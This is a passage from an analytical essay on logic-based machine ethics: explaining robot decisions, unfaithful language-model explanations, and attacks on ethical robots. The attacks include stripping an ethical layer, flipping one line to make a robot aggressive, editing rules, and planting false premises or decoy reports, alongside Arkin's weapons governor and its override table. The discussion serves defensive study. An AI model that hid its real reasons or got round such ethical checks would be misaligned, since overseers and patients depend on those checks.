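3. These two arguments cannot both stand.
4. Her obligations now have to be consistent with the fact that she isn't going, so the norm that she ought to go is inapplicable. The opposing argument relies on that norm and is defeated.

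Van Berkel and Straßer require the explainer to answer every objection to the arguments in steps 1 and 4 and to show that the two defences are consistent with each other. The dialogue is supposed to reveal whether the listener's duty exists and whether it conflicts with anything, so they don't assume either. If the nurse wrongly believes that the code obliges R2 to save money, there will be no argument for that duty, and she will learn that the code doesn't impose it.

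This method identifies exactly which norm is defeated. In Billie's case it is the duty to go, whereas a less precise method might identify the rule about telling instead. The wording still needs care, because "inapplicable" could suggest that Billie did nothing wrong. She has broken her duty to help, and an explanation in English should include that.

An explanation of an exception has to mention priorities. Suppose a patient in severe pain is allergic to the drug. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) uses an axiom that cancels the obligation for the less preferred action when two actions conflict. The nurse would learn that the code ranks avoiding the allergic reaction above relieving the pain. Ciabattoni and colleagues instead look for the facts that change the verdict, in this case the allergy. The nurse would probably want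 both explanations, since she can question the priority and retest for the allergy.

Explaining why a robot has no verdict is harder. Ciabattoni and colleagues argue that countermodels are often the best way to show that an obligation doesn't hold, and perhaps the only way. But in the countermodel for the robot at the locked cabinet, the patient received her drug by some physically absurd route, which few nurses would find helpful. "The code doesn't settle whether R2 may open the cabinet" would be clearer, and the overseers would know what to fix.

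Permissions can raise the same difficulty. In *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023), an act is permitted when nobody can prove an obligation to the contrary, so explaining a permission means reporting that the search for such a proof failed. The 2006 rule requires a proof of permission, which the robot can at least show people.

### Using a language model for the wording

Unlike templates, language models can summarise. Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2023), in *Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal-Logic Proofs*, trained a model called Pegasus to turn proofs into short English explanations. They wrote 20 pairs of proofs and explanations for training and kept 10 more for testing. The proofs were about the weather and used a small logic with four rules of inference. It had operators for what an agent perceives, believes and desires, but none for obligation.

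They compared the outputs with the proofs by hand. They report that six of the ten matched the logical content of the proof, two others were logically correct but did not match, and three were neither. That adds up to eleven outputs for ten proofs, so at least one of these counts is wrong. The 60% success rate is very uncertain anyway with so few examples, and current models would probably do better.

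The mistakes are more informative than the rate. The conclusion of one proof was that an agent wants an umbrella or a rain jacket, but the model wrote that the agent wants "umbrellas and rain jackets". If a hospital's code requires R2 to call a doctor or a nurse before raising a dose, the same mistake would make R2 seem to have broken the code whenever it called only one. All the model's sentences were grammatical, so a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the English alone. Template systems sometimes make small grammatical errors, but these are much less dangerous.

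Even one of the successes is doubtful for ethical purposes. The proof inferred that the road was slippery from the premises that it was raining and that rain or snow makes the road slippery. The model's summary was that the agent believes the road is slippery because it believes that it is raining or snowing. Giancola and colleagues judged this excellent, partly because it was shorter than the human version. The summary leaves out the general rule, which a reader can supply for rain and roads but not as easily when the verdict depends on a hospital's code. The rule is also the part that an overseer chose and may want to change.

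A language model could also add a plausible reason that is not in the proof, such as "to keep the patient comfortable", or change "must" to "should". Giancola and colleagues suggest combining the model with a rule-based system that ensures the text matches the proof. A hospital could also use prewritten sentences for verdicts and rules, and let the model write only the connecting words.

Taking those fixed sentences from the original English code, which the overseers have already approved, can hide mistakes made in translating the code into logic. If someone had written s → ¬Ow instead of s → O¬w, an explanation that quoted the original rule would not reveal the error. A template applied to the mistaken formula would produce "if the patient is in severe pain, R2 does not have to withhold the drug", and an attentive nurse would notice that something was wrong.

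### Explanations that let people find mistakes

An explanation can be faithful to the proof without being understood, and the listener can understand it without being able to tell that a premise is false. Suppose that at ten in the evening a nurse gives a dose to another patient but records it under the name of H2, R2's patient. The code forbids a second dose within four hours. At midnight H2 is in severe pain, and R2 withholds her drug. Its proof is valid, but H2 never had the first dose. The night nurse might receive any of these explanations:

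| Explanation | Faithful to the proof? | Easy to understand? | Helps her find the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "H2 seems comfortable." | No | Yes | No |
| The whole proof in symbols | Yes | No | Only with a logician's help |
| "H2 had a dose at ten, and the code forbids another before two." | Yes | Yes | Only if she already has doubts |
| "The drug record shows a dose for H2 at ten, entered by the evening nurse. The code forbids another before two." | Yes | Yes | Yes, because she can ask the evening nurse |

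The third explanation is faithful but misleading because it presents a false premise as a fact, so anyone who reads it will conclude that H2 has had her drug. The fourth gives the source of the premise, so the nurse knows where to look. Giancola and colleagues used a logic that makes this distinction easy to keep, because its formulas record what an agent believes and it can derive a belief from what the agent perceived. If a summary drops "R2 believes" to save space, it presents the robot's belief as a fact about the patient.

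Finding mistakes may also require information that the proof doesn't use. H2's severe pain is evidence that she never had the dose, but a minimal explanation would omit it, since the rule about repeat doses applies whether or not she is in pain. Giancola and colleagues would also count mentioning it as an error, because their standard excludes anything without a counterpart in the proof. R2 could report the pain separately, under a heading such as "Other facts about this patient".

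Mayn and van Deemter, in *Towards Generating Effective Explanations of Logical Formulas*, observe that people have long generated English from logic but have paid little attention to whether it works for readers, and they recommend studies with readers. Such a study could insert a false premise into some of the proofs and count how often nurses find it with each kind of explanation. This would be a better test than asking people whether an explanation is clear, because the third explanation in the table would score well on clarity.

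### A language model's account of its own reasoning

A hospital could skip the proof, let a language model make the decision and ask it why. The model would generate its answer as new text, which would probably be fluent and easy to understand but need not reflect what produced the decision. Suppose the model delays H2's drug because its instructions mention the hospital's budget. When the nurse asks for a reason, the answer may cite the rule about repeat doses. Confirming that the rule exists would not show her that the budget caused the delay.

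R2's proof has a closer connection to what R2 does, provided that its software really blocks every act without a proof. R2 needed the proof before it could act, so the proof correctly explains why the software let the act through, even if it doesn't describe how the prover searched. It does not explain why R2 chose this act over other permitted ones. If R2 was permitted to give the drug at two or at half past two and it waited, the reason for the delay lies in its planner. When the planner is a language model, the hospital may not have a faithful explanation of that choice.

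Recent tests give a further reason for caution. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) had 24 language models write, check and repair proofs. Many of the proofs were in NDL, the proof language that Konstantine Arkoudas invented and that he and his co-authors used in their 2006 paper. The models often made errors in their proofs that they rejected when they saw the same step by itself. Some models also contradicted their own explanations or reversed a verdict halfway through an answer.

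This shows that a model may use a step in an argument that it would reject if asked about it, so an overseer can't assume that the model would accept every line it writes. It didn't test whether models describe their own decisions truthfully. Performance also varied widely, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 94% on one proof-writing task, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. These models are no longer the newest, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou report very rapid progress, but also tasks that no model could solve.

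If a model writes its argument in NDL, a proof checker can reject invalid steps, but the model may have reached its verdict another way.

### Records, trust and blame

An explanation given later should describe the decision as it was made. Suppose R2 withholds the drug at midnight, the evening nurse corrects the drug record at one o'clock, and an investigator asks the next day why R2 withheld the drug. If R2 searches for a new proof using the corrected record, it will find that it ought to have given the drug. To explain its original decision, R2 needs to have saved the premises and proof it used at midnight.

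Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a robot controller with an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that logs the operation of its ethical layer. They argue that people must be able to understand how the robot got from its data to its conclusion, so records of sensor data and control processes are not enough. They therefore wrote the ethical rules in a language that represents beliefs, goals and rules explicitly. Records of this reasoning would let investigators diagnose an accident and let other people judge whether the robot's reasons match their own ethics. Bremner and colleagues also want outsiders to have access to the data, and complain that makers of partly autonomous vehicles had let only their own experts see it.

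They cite P7001, a transparency standard that the engineers' association IEEE was still developing when they wrote, as a sign that this view was becoming mainstream. They use "transparent" to mean that people can inspect and question the robot's reasoning, so displaying a reason on a screen would not be enough to make R2 transparent.

Giancola and colleagues believe that people will not trust an advanced AI system unless it can explain its decisions. Their experiment measured how well the explanations matched the proofs, so it provides no evidence about trust. Research on blame suggests how an explanation might affect people's reactions. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) summarises a 2014 theory by Bertram Malle and colleagues that people first detect that someone has violated a norm, then consider who caused the violation, whether it was intentional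 and what the reasons were. Selfish reasons increase blame, and self-defence or a greater good usually reduces it.

If people judge robots the same way, an explanation could change their verdict at several points. H2's family would see that R2 withheld the drug deliberately, but did so to prevent an overdose. They might then blame the evening nurse for the wrong entry, or the hospital for relying on a single record. However, the theory describes how people blame other people and would need testing with robots.

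An explanation can reduce blame without being a good one. "H2 seems comfortable" might calm the family just as well as the truth. An experiment on trust should therefore give some people accurate explanations and others false ones for the same act, and measure whether their trust depends on which they received. If trust doesn't depend on accuracy, a hospital that wants to be trusted has little incentive to pay for the proofs.

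## Theft, tampering and hostile users

The evening nurse who recorded a dose under the wrong name made an honest mistake. Someone who wanted H2 to suffer could have made the same entry on purpose, and R2 would have found the same valid proof for withholding her drug. A proof covers a system as its builders left it. An adversary can change the system, change the ethical code inside it, or choose what it receives as input:

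| What the adversary changes | Example on the ward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A thief removes the component that blocks acts without a proof | R2 acts without any proof |
| The ethical code | An intruder edits the rule about pain medication | R2 has valid proofs from the wrong rule |
| The inputs | Somebody records a dose that the patient never had | R2 has valid proofs from the right rule and a false fact |

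A proof checker doesn't help in any of these cases. In the first, nobody runs it, and in the other two the proofs are valid.

### The stolen robot

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) raised the problem of theft themselves in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*. Suppose NATO equips every military robot with an excellent ethical control system, but installs it as a program on top of the robot's operating system. Terrorists who steal one of the robots can delete the program and still have a working weapon. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare such a program to a car's speed limiter, which owners can disable with instructions from the internet without affecting how the car drives. People have much more to gain from removing a military robot's ethical controls than from disabling a speed limiter.

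In the main story, which involves no thief, a healthcare company in 2084 adds a "deep-empathy" module called COLT to the robots that care for its dying patients. One patient has leukaemia and a six-year-old daughter who will probably end up on the streets. His robot comes across a recording of a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT instructs the robot to do the same. The company's chief robotics officer had approved the module because it seemed to pose no ethical risk.

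For both cases, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system that separates all the robot's higher-level modules from its sensors and motors. Every action has to pass through this layer, including actions from modules added later. Ideally it would also certify every change to the robot's software. They want every robot operating system to include one, even if the modules above it have their own safeguards.

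### Two harmless modules and a drug sale

They demonstrate the idea in standard deontic logic (SDL). Each module's description lists its knowledge and what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden. COLT's description includes a duty to take care of the patient's needs. A second module, GEN, gathers information and has found that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any. The robot's own knowledge includes some general truths, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts.

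Let t mean that the robot takes care of the patient's needs, n that the patient needs money, g that the robot gives him money, m that it has money, d that it sells drugs, l that it does some other, legal work, and i that it acts illegally. The premises are:

1. Ot (COLT)
2. n (GEN)
3. ¬l (GEN)
4. (t ∧ n) → g (robot)
5. g → m (robot)
6. m → (d ∨ l) (robot)
7. d → i (robot)
8. O¬i (designers)

A simple safety check would test each module separately against the robot's own knowledge. COLT passes because neither it nor the robot's general truths include the fact that this patient needs money. GEN passes because it declares no duties or prohibitions. The designers' prohibition isn't part of either test. The substrate instead puts all the premises together, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that a theorem prover called SNARK found an inconsistency. In SDL the argument would go like this:

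9. t → i (from 2 to 7)
10. Ot → Oi (from 9)
11. Oi (from 1 and 10, modus ponens)
12. ¬O¬i (from 11 and axiom A3)

Line 12 contradicts line 8, so the substrate can refuse the new module before the robot sells anything.

Line 10 has the same flaw as the ward robot's attempt to open the locked cabinet, because t → i depends on facts about one patient and so isn't a theorem. A model finder could find a model in which the first eight lines are all true and, in the acceptable worlds, the robot looks after the patient and he doesn't need money. The designers can repair the argument by adding O(t → i), which treats the patient's poverty and the lack of legal work as fixed.

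They may not need the contradiction, though. The robot's knowledge also includes t as a plain fact, so i, the statement that the robot will act illegally, follows directly. In SDL, a forbidden act that happens violates a duty but doesn't create a contradiction. A substrate that searched a plan's consequences for forbidden acts would still stop the sale.

When the substrate finds a conflict, it could discard the new module or repair the premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest looking for the smallest set of changes that restores consistency, perhaps by counting them. This would be dangerous if the module were hostile. Deleting COLT's duty and deleting the prohibition on illegal acts each count as one change, so a robot that repaired itself by counting might remove the rule it was supposed to enforce. To prevent this, the designers would have to exempt their own rules from repair.

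### What the substrate depends on

The check is reliable only if the modules' descriptions are accurate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord let a module work in any way, including by using a neural network or throwing "darts at a wall", as long as it comes with a description. A careless supplier may describe a module badly, and a hostile one can leave out the duty in line 1, in which case the combined premises are consistent and the module passes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention that a program might construct the descriptions automatically, but no program can determine what every possible module will do from its code, and doing so is very hard in practice for neural networks.

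The substrate also checks each action, which gives it a second chance to catch a dishonest module. This helps if something other than the module describes the action. If COLT requests permission to "hand a parcel to a visitor", the substrate needs a way to detect that the parcel contains methamphetamine.

The proposal also requires access to operating systems, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that their laboratory had no healthcare or military robots that gave it this access. Their prototype worked alongside a robot platform called DIARC, which called on it only in situations that seemed ethically charged. The prototype handled these first with fast, shallow rules, then by comparison with past decisions, and finally with two slower layers of deontic logic. They acknowledged that this design did not meet their requirement, because most actions never reached the ethical system.

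Even full access might not stop a thief. In the future they recommend, nobody can strip out the robot's ethics as easily as in the NATO case, but they stipulate this without demonstrating it. An operating system is also software, and someone with a robot on a workbench can try to replace it. Manufacturers could build chips that run only software with a valid digital signature, but a thief might still connect the motors to a different computer. The substrate therefore protects better against bad modules than against theft, where it can at most make the robot hard to convert.

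The substrate would also need to be verified, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted work on this to start as soon as possible. They were encouraged by verified kernels such as seL4, but noted that very few people had the training for such work and that the ethical logics would make it harder. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was then funding games whose players would help to verify software without realising it, and Govindarajulu had designed games for the harder task of finding the proofs. AI systems that write proofs now look more promising than game players for this work.

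Engineers could plausibly prove that no module reaches the motors except through the substrate, because a kernel's specification already covers which programs may send messages to which others. Proving that the substrate gives the right verdicts is much harder, for the same reasons that it is hard to prove any ethical code correct.

In their part of *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu later defended the substrate as the only way to guarantee that a robot's ethics stay in force against "cybercriminals". But a substrate constrains only the robots that contain it, and they also worried that a machine built by their method might be "pulverized (or at least brushed aside)" by unethical machines with more power or intelligence. They hoped to build ethical machines that are stronger, as "guardians"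 of humanity, but left that for later work.

### One changed line

A thief who removes a robot's ethical component loses any abilities that came with it, so reversing the component may be more useful. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how difficult this is, using two 60-centimetre Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena.

The experiment was based on a swindler's shell game in which a robot assistant with X-ray vision helps a player find the ball. The arena had two buttons, one correct and one wrong. A red robot stood in for the human player and set off towards one of the buttons without knowing which was correct. Its assistant, a blue robot, knew. About once a second, the assistant considered five options: do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button.

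For each option it predicted where both robots would end up. It assumed that the player was heading for whichever button lay closest to its direction of movement, that robots on a collision course would stop half a metre apart, and that the player would go wherever the assistant pointed. It then gave each robot a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the robot's predicted final distance in metres from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores more than 0.99. The assistant took the option with the highest value if the highest and lowest values differed by more than 0.2.

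One line of the program determined whose score counted. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of it:

| Value of an option | If the player heads for the correct button | If the player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The player's score (ethical) | Does nothing, and the player wins | Points to the correct button, and the player switches and wins |
| The assistant's own score (competitive) | Takes the correct button and blocks the player | Takes the correct button and lets the player lose |
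| Minus the player's score (aggressive) | Points to the wrong button, and the player switches and loses | Does nothing, and the player loses |

The aggressive version gains nothing for itself. It succeeds because the experimenters programmed the player, a red robot, to trust its advice. The experiment shows that a robot can use the same ability to predict what will help someone and what will hurt them. It doesn't show how much damage the aggressive version could do to people, since a person might stop listening after losing twice.

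### Swapping the code in a logic-based robot

The Nao assistant scored outcomes. It did not construct proofs, and it had no formulas about obligation or permission. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), which sets out the general design, describes that design as appropriate for consequentialist ethics. The Nao assistant's weakness might therefore not apply to R2.

R2's rule about pain medication is s → O¬w, which obliges it not to withhold the drug from anyone in severe pain. If an intruder deletes the negation sign, the rule becomes s → Ow, and R2 ought to withhold the drug from all of these patients. The prover will derive this obligation as easily as it derived the original one, and its proofs will be valid. The hospital could have expected this, because the method is meant to work with any ethical theory that people can formalise. R2's knowledge of which doses are dangerous can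 help prevent an overdose, but an intruder could also use it to cause one.

The intruder could do even more by adding the new rule and leaving the old one in place. Under SDL the two rules contradict each other whenever a patient is in severe pain, so every act can be proved permissible. This attack has no equivalent against the Nao assistant. To prevent the attack, R2 would have to check its premises for consistency before relying on any proof, and stop if the check failed or ran out of time.

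Logic makes the change somewhat easier to detect, because a nurse could notice the altered rule in an explanation that R2 generated from the installed formula, whereas the Nao assistant could output only a number. However, this helps only if the intruder leaves the explanation program alone and somebody reads the explanation before the patient has spent a night in pain.

### Encryption, law and Winfield's change of mind

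In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield considered making a robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and disabling it if the check failed. They thought this feasible but unlikely to stop determined hackers, and concluded that preventing unethical robots is "beyond the scope of engineering" and needs regulation and legislation.

The published version, Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), separates three risks. A manufacturer might build in subtle unethical behaviour for profit, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on diesel emissions tests. A user or technician might choose harmful settings, by accident or on purpose. The manufacturer could prevent this by making the ethics settings impossible to adjust. The most serious risk is hacking, for example of the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, but hackers can steal the keys.

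A failed server check disables the robot in the 2016 version, but in the 2018 version it disables only the ethical rules and the robot keeps running. An attacker would therefore only need to block the connection to stop the 2016 robot or make the 2018 robot run without its ethical rules. Stopping seems safer for a car park attendant, but R2's patient would wait for her drug either way, so the hospital would also need a nurse who can take over.

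Laws could work well against the first risk, since a manufacturer has money and a reputation to lose. Regulators could also reduce the other two by requiring signed software and independent inspection. But laws are unlikely to deter a terrorist group that has already stolen a robot. Vanderelst and Winfield seem to have reached a similar view in 2018, since they had serious doubts, even with strong governance, about putting explicit ethical decision-making into real-world robots whose failures could endanger people.

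Their reason is that a few rules control an explicitly ethical robot's behaviour, which makes the robot "uniquely vulnerable" to attack. They argue that an ordinary robot would be far harder for a hacker to turn into a weapon. They did not test this, since all three versions of their assistant had the same ethical layer. The claim is most plausible for robots that were given the ability to predict people's behaviour only to make them ethical. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid hitting them, so removing its ethical rules would leave most of the dangerous ability in place.

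Winfield had earlier argued in *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* that the benefits of ethical robots "far outweigh any ethical hazards". In a 2018 Robohub post, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he wrote that he was no longer sure. He evidently still has doubts in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025). He also reports that no ethical robots exist yet outside research, and considers the ethics of the people who make and use robots much more urgent.

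### Guns that refuse to fire

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, take the opposite approach and propose putting ethical reasoning into weapons. Their example is the shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. An AI guarding the gunman's rifle would have disabled it in the car park, based on where the rifle was and what it could legitimately be used for. Police guns would still have worked.

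The researchers ran two simulations with their prover, ShadowProver, on an Apple laptop. In the first, a gunman tries to shoot an innocent person. The AI uses the principle that killing is wrong because it cuts off all the victim's future goals, and proves that firing is forbidden. It then looks for an exception under the doctrine of double effect, finds none and locks the gun. This took less than a second. In the second, killing the gunman would save four police officers. The AI proves that the doctrine permits the shot and leaves the gun unlocked. This took three seconds.

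Three seconds is a long time for an officer under fire, although the program had not been optimised. The first simulation also locks the gun if the prover fails to prove an exception, so a woman defending herself would find her gun locked if the prover ran out of time.

One of the listed formulas forbids preventing another person from achieving their goals, unless double effect overrides the prohibition. This covers far more than killing, since a pharmacist who refuses a forged prescription prevents someone from achieving a goal, and so does a lock on a gunman's rifle. Someone would have to narrow the rule before it could govern real weapons.

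Bringsjord and colleagues reply to four objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The technology is a pipe dream | The group has developed it for more than 15 years, and the simulations support its feasibility |
| The AI should enforce the law, not ethics | The same logic can enforce the law alone, but some local laws differ widely from standard Western ethics |
| Outlaw manufacturers will sell guns without the AI | AI systems that watch a city through its sensors could stop armed attackers on their way |
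| Hackers will remove the AI | Engineers can build the ethics into hardware that nobody can alter |

The last two replies matter most here, because the hostile user owns the device and can spend as much time alone with it as he wants. The authors accept that this problem needs a longer discussion. Unalterable hardware would make tampering harder, but it would also preserve mistakes. If engineers discovered that the prover got self-defence cases wrong, they couldn't fix the error in guns already sold. If they kept a way to update the guns, an attacker could try to use it too.

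The third reply concerns attacks like the one on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris, whose perpetrators used rifles that others had bought in Slovakia, modified and smuggled into France. A network that watched for such weapons across a city might stop some attacks. It would also have to infer what people intend, which the paper lists as a basic requirement, and attackers have good reason to hide their intentions. Whoever controlled the network could also change its ethical code, which would do far more harm than changing the code of one robot.

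The other example is more convincing. A car could measure the driver's blood alcohol and not start if it is above 0.08%. Drunk drivers killed over 10,000 people in the United States in 2017. The car needs only one measurement and a threshold, so nobody has to formalise what makes killing wrong, though the driver could get a sober friend to take the test.

### Planted premises

An adversary who can't touch R2's software may still be able to give it false data. He could add a dose to H2's record so that R2 withholds her drug, or delete one so that R2 gives her an overdose. In either case, R2 would have a valid proof for its action from the ethical code its overseers approved.

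Deliberate errors are worse than accidental ones because an adversary chooses them for their effect. If he knows the code, he can use his own prover to work out which false fact would produce the verdict he wants. Test results are also much weaker evidence that a robot will act correctly when it faces an adversary, because a robot that handled 2.2 million randomly chosen cases correctly might still fail in a case he designed.

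The false premise can also be about something other than the patient. Dennis points out in the paper with Nallur and colleagues that mistakes can enter through the ethical knowledge people encode, even if the reasoning is correct. Her example is a smart home that should turn on the lights when a family has to evacuate at night. Double effect forbids the home from intending a harm, so the engineers have to label the electricity the lights use as either harmless or unintended. An intruder who changed that label could keep the lights off during a fire without changing the ethical principle or the prover.

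An attacker might be able to do harm without causing a false verdict. If he fed R2 contradictory reports about a patient, R2 would stop and consult its overseers while the patient waited. If he did this for every patient at once, he would also overwhelm the overseers.

### Weighing conflicting reports

The adjudicating agent that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2021 offers a partial defence, because it doesn't have to accept every report as true. In their scenario, a NATO squad suspects that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians. The squad has to decide whether to destroy the building, which may still have civilians inside. The adjudicator tests one condition of the doctrine of double effect, that the good effects sufficiently outweigh the bad. This condition holds only if people inside are planning an attack and no civilians are there.

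The adjudicator's belief in a claim has four levels of strength. At level 1, at least one other agent believes the claim. At level 2, believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgement, and at level 3, more reasonable than believing the opposite. At level 4, every agent believes it. One claim is more reasonable than another, other things being equal, if more agents believe it. The reports arrive in this order:

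| Report | What the agent concludes about the condition | Strength of the adjudicator's belief that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | It fails | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports someone both inside and not inside | No conclusion | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | It holds | 1 |
| The repaired drone looks through a window and sees civilians with a car engine | It fails | 3 |

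The adjudicator therefore doesn't sanction the attack. But the second value doesn't seem to follow from the definitions. At that stage, one agent believes the condition fails, one has no view and none believes it holds, so the level should be 3 if a tie counts as "more reasonable" and 1 if it doesn't. Each stage took about 3 to 4 seconds.

The result is reassuring, since a single radar report could otherwise have led to the deaths of two mechanics. But the two drones that outvote the radar contradict each other, because the first found the building empty and the second saw civilians in it. They agree only that the attack would be wrong, and the first has the wrong reason. An adversary could exploit this, because false reports wouldn't have to be consistent with each other as long as they led to the same verdict.

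The scenario allows for broken sensors but not for deliberately false reports. If an adversary added three false drones to the network, they would outvote the genuine agents. Bringsjord and colleagues want the adjudicator to weigh the arguments behind each report as well as counting reports, which would help if the false drones could offer only weak arguments. The method begins after perception has turned sensor data into formulas, so a convincing decoy would deceive the drone before any adjudication began. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that robots perceive the world far less well than people do. They had implemented only part of the reasoning and had not yet built it into a robot's operating system.

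On the ward, R2 could compare the drug record with the pump's log and a count of the vials in the cabinet, and act on whatever at least two of them supported. Suppose an adversary has a 10% chance of falsifying each source. If the three are independent, his chance of falsifying at least two is 2.8%. If all three pass through the same hospital server, he may need to break into only that server, and his chance is still 10%.

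## Use in war

An armed robot always has an enemy who may try to deceive it, a problem a hospital robot may never face. The best-known design for keeping an armed robot within the rules is the ethical governor of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the robot's weapons, and it blocks any lethal action that fails its tests. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. The US Army paid for the research, and Arkin's laboratory tested a prototype in simulation in 2009.

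### From rules to permission to fire

The governor's rules are called constraints. Each one is either a prohibition or an obligation, with an English description for the operator and a logical condition for the program. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a long-term memory, and changing them takes two people's permission. The rules of engagement, which are the orders about when and where to use force on a particular mission, go into a short-term memory. One of the prohibitions applies whenever this condition is true:

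TargetDiscriminated ∧ TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

In other words, the robot has identified its target, and the target is close to a cultural landmark. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. Turn the sensor data and other information into statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks). A target counts as identified only if the robot's certainty reaches a threshold that people set before the mission.
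2. Evaluate every active prohibition. If any of their conditions is true, block the attack.
3. Evaluate every active obligation. If none of their conditions is true, block the attack.
4. Search for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition or causing too much collateral damage. If there is no such combination, block the attack.
5. Otherwise, allow it.

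If F₁ to Fₙ are the conditions of the prohibitions and G₁ to Gₘ those of the obligations, an attack gets past steps 2 and 3 only when

¬F₁ ∧ ... ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ (G₁ ∨ ... ∨ Gₘ)

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that lethal force must be obligatory as well as permissible, partly because this makes it easier to trace a killing to an order that somebody wrote. This is stricter than the 2006 rule, under which a proof of permission is enough.

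The governor also handles conflicts that make a code inconsistent in standard deontic logic. Suppose the rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack a group of fighters, but the laws of war forbid the attack because the fighters are standing in a cemetery. The governor checks prohibitions first, so they always override obligations.

The prototype uses less deontic logic than its terms may suggest. "Prohibition" and "obligation" are labels on ordinary propositional formulas, and a small interpreter calculates whether each formula is true. Arkin told Weng in an interview that the logic "doesn't have to be deep" because the rules are often so explicit. These calculations always finish, so the robot never has to wait for a prover. The difficult reasoning lies in deciding whether statements like TargetDiscriminated are true, and the interpreter takes those answers as given.

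Step 4 is the proportionality calculation. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. For each release position it estimates the damage to buildings and the number of casualties, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. It then looks up how much collateral damage is acceptable for a target of this military importance:

| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
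|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If even the best position does too much damage, the program tries the next weapon. Arkin's group describes the values in this table as purely hypothetical. They would matter a great deal in practice, since the last row sets no limit on damage.

### Two simulated missions

In both demonstrations, an unmanned aircraft searches for enemy forces, and its control software proposes to attack every enemy it identifies. In the first, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The governor blocks the attack under the rule about cultural landmarks. The scenario is based on a real decision in 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

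In the second, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The rules of engagement require an attack on convoys. The governor rejects release positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and finds one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi.

The aircraft also carried Hellfire missiles. The prototype assumes that a Hellfire harms civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, so a Hellfire might have spared the taxi. But its assumed chance of destroying such a convoy is only 20%, compared with 90% for the bomb. A commander might reasonably choose either weapon, but the published algorithm never compares them because it stops at the first weapon whose damage is acceptable.

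Both scenarios began with a correctly identified target, so neither tested whether the aircraft could recognise a fighter. Arkin's group calls accurate identification in the fog of war a "major assumption" of the research. Nobody in the simulations hid, surrendered or pretended to be someone else. The demonstrations therefore show only what a valid proof would show, that the program applies its rules correctly to true statements.

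### Overruling the governor

An operator can overrule the governor in either direction:

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Hold fire | On | Can fire |
| Fire | Off | Can fire |
| Fire | On | Cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack immediately, but it takes two authorised people to force an attack the system has prohibited. The operator first has to read an explanation of each prohibition the attack would violate and tick it off. The system then reports the override to higher authorities, including military lawyers.

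The table is dangerous if engineers build it literally, with a single override signal. Suppose an operator switches the override on to stop an attack on a convoy. Then the convoy passes a hospital, and the governor's decision changes to "hold fire". The override is still on, so it reverses that decision to "can fire". Separate signals for "hold" and "fire" would avoid this.

Arkin and colleagues took the idea of a forced attack from Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, who allows leaders to override the laws of war only when they face "imminent catastrophe". They want people, not the robot, to make this decision. But they don't recommend using the override, and suggest that designers might be wise to leave it out so that the system can err only by failing to fire.

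### The comparison with human soldiers

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, argues that robots could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though it doesn't expect them to behave perfectly in battle. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure about a target. It has no fear or anger, may have better sensors, and can combine information from many sources faster than a person. It needn't ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, a human habit that may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also report crimes by the soldiers around it.

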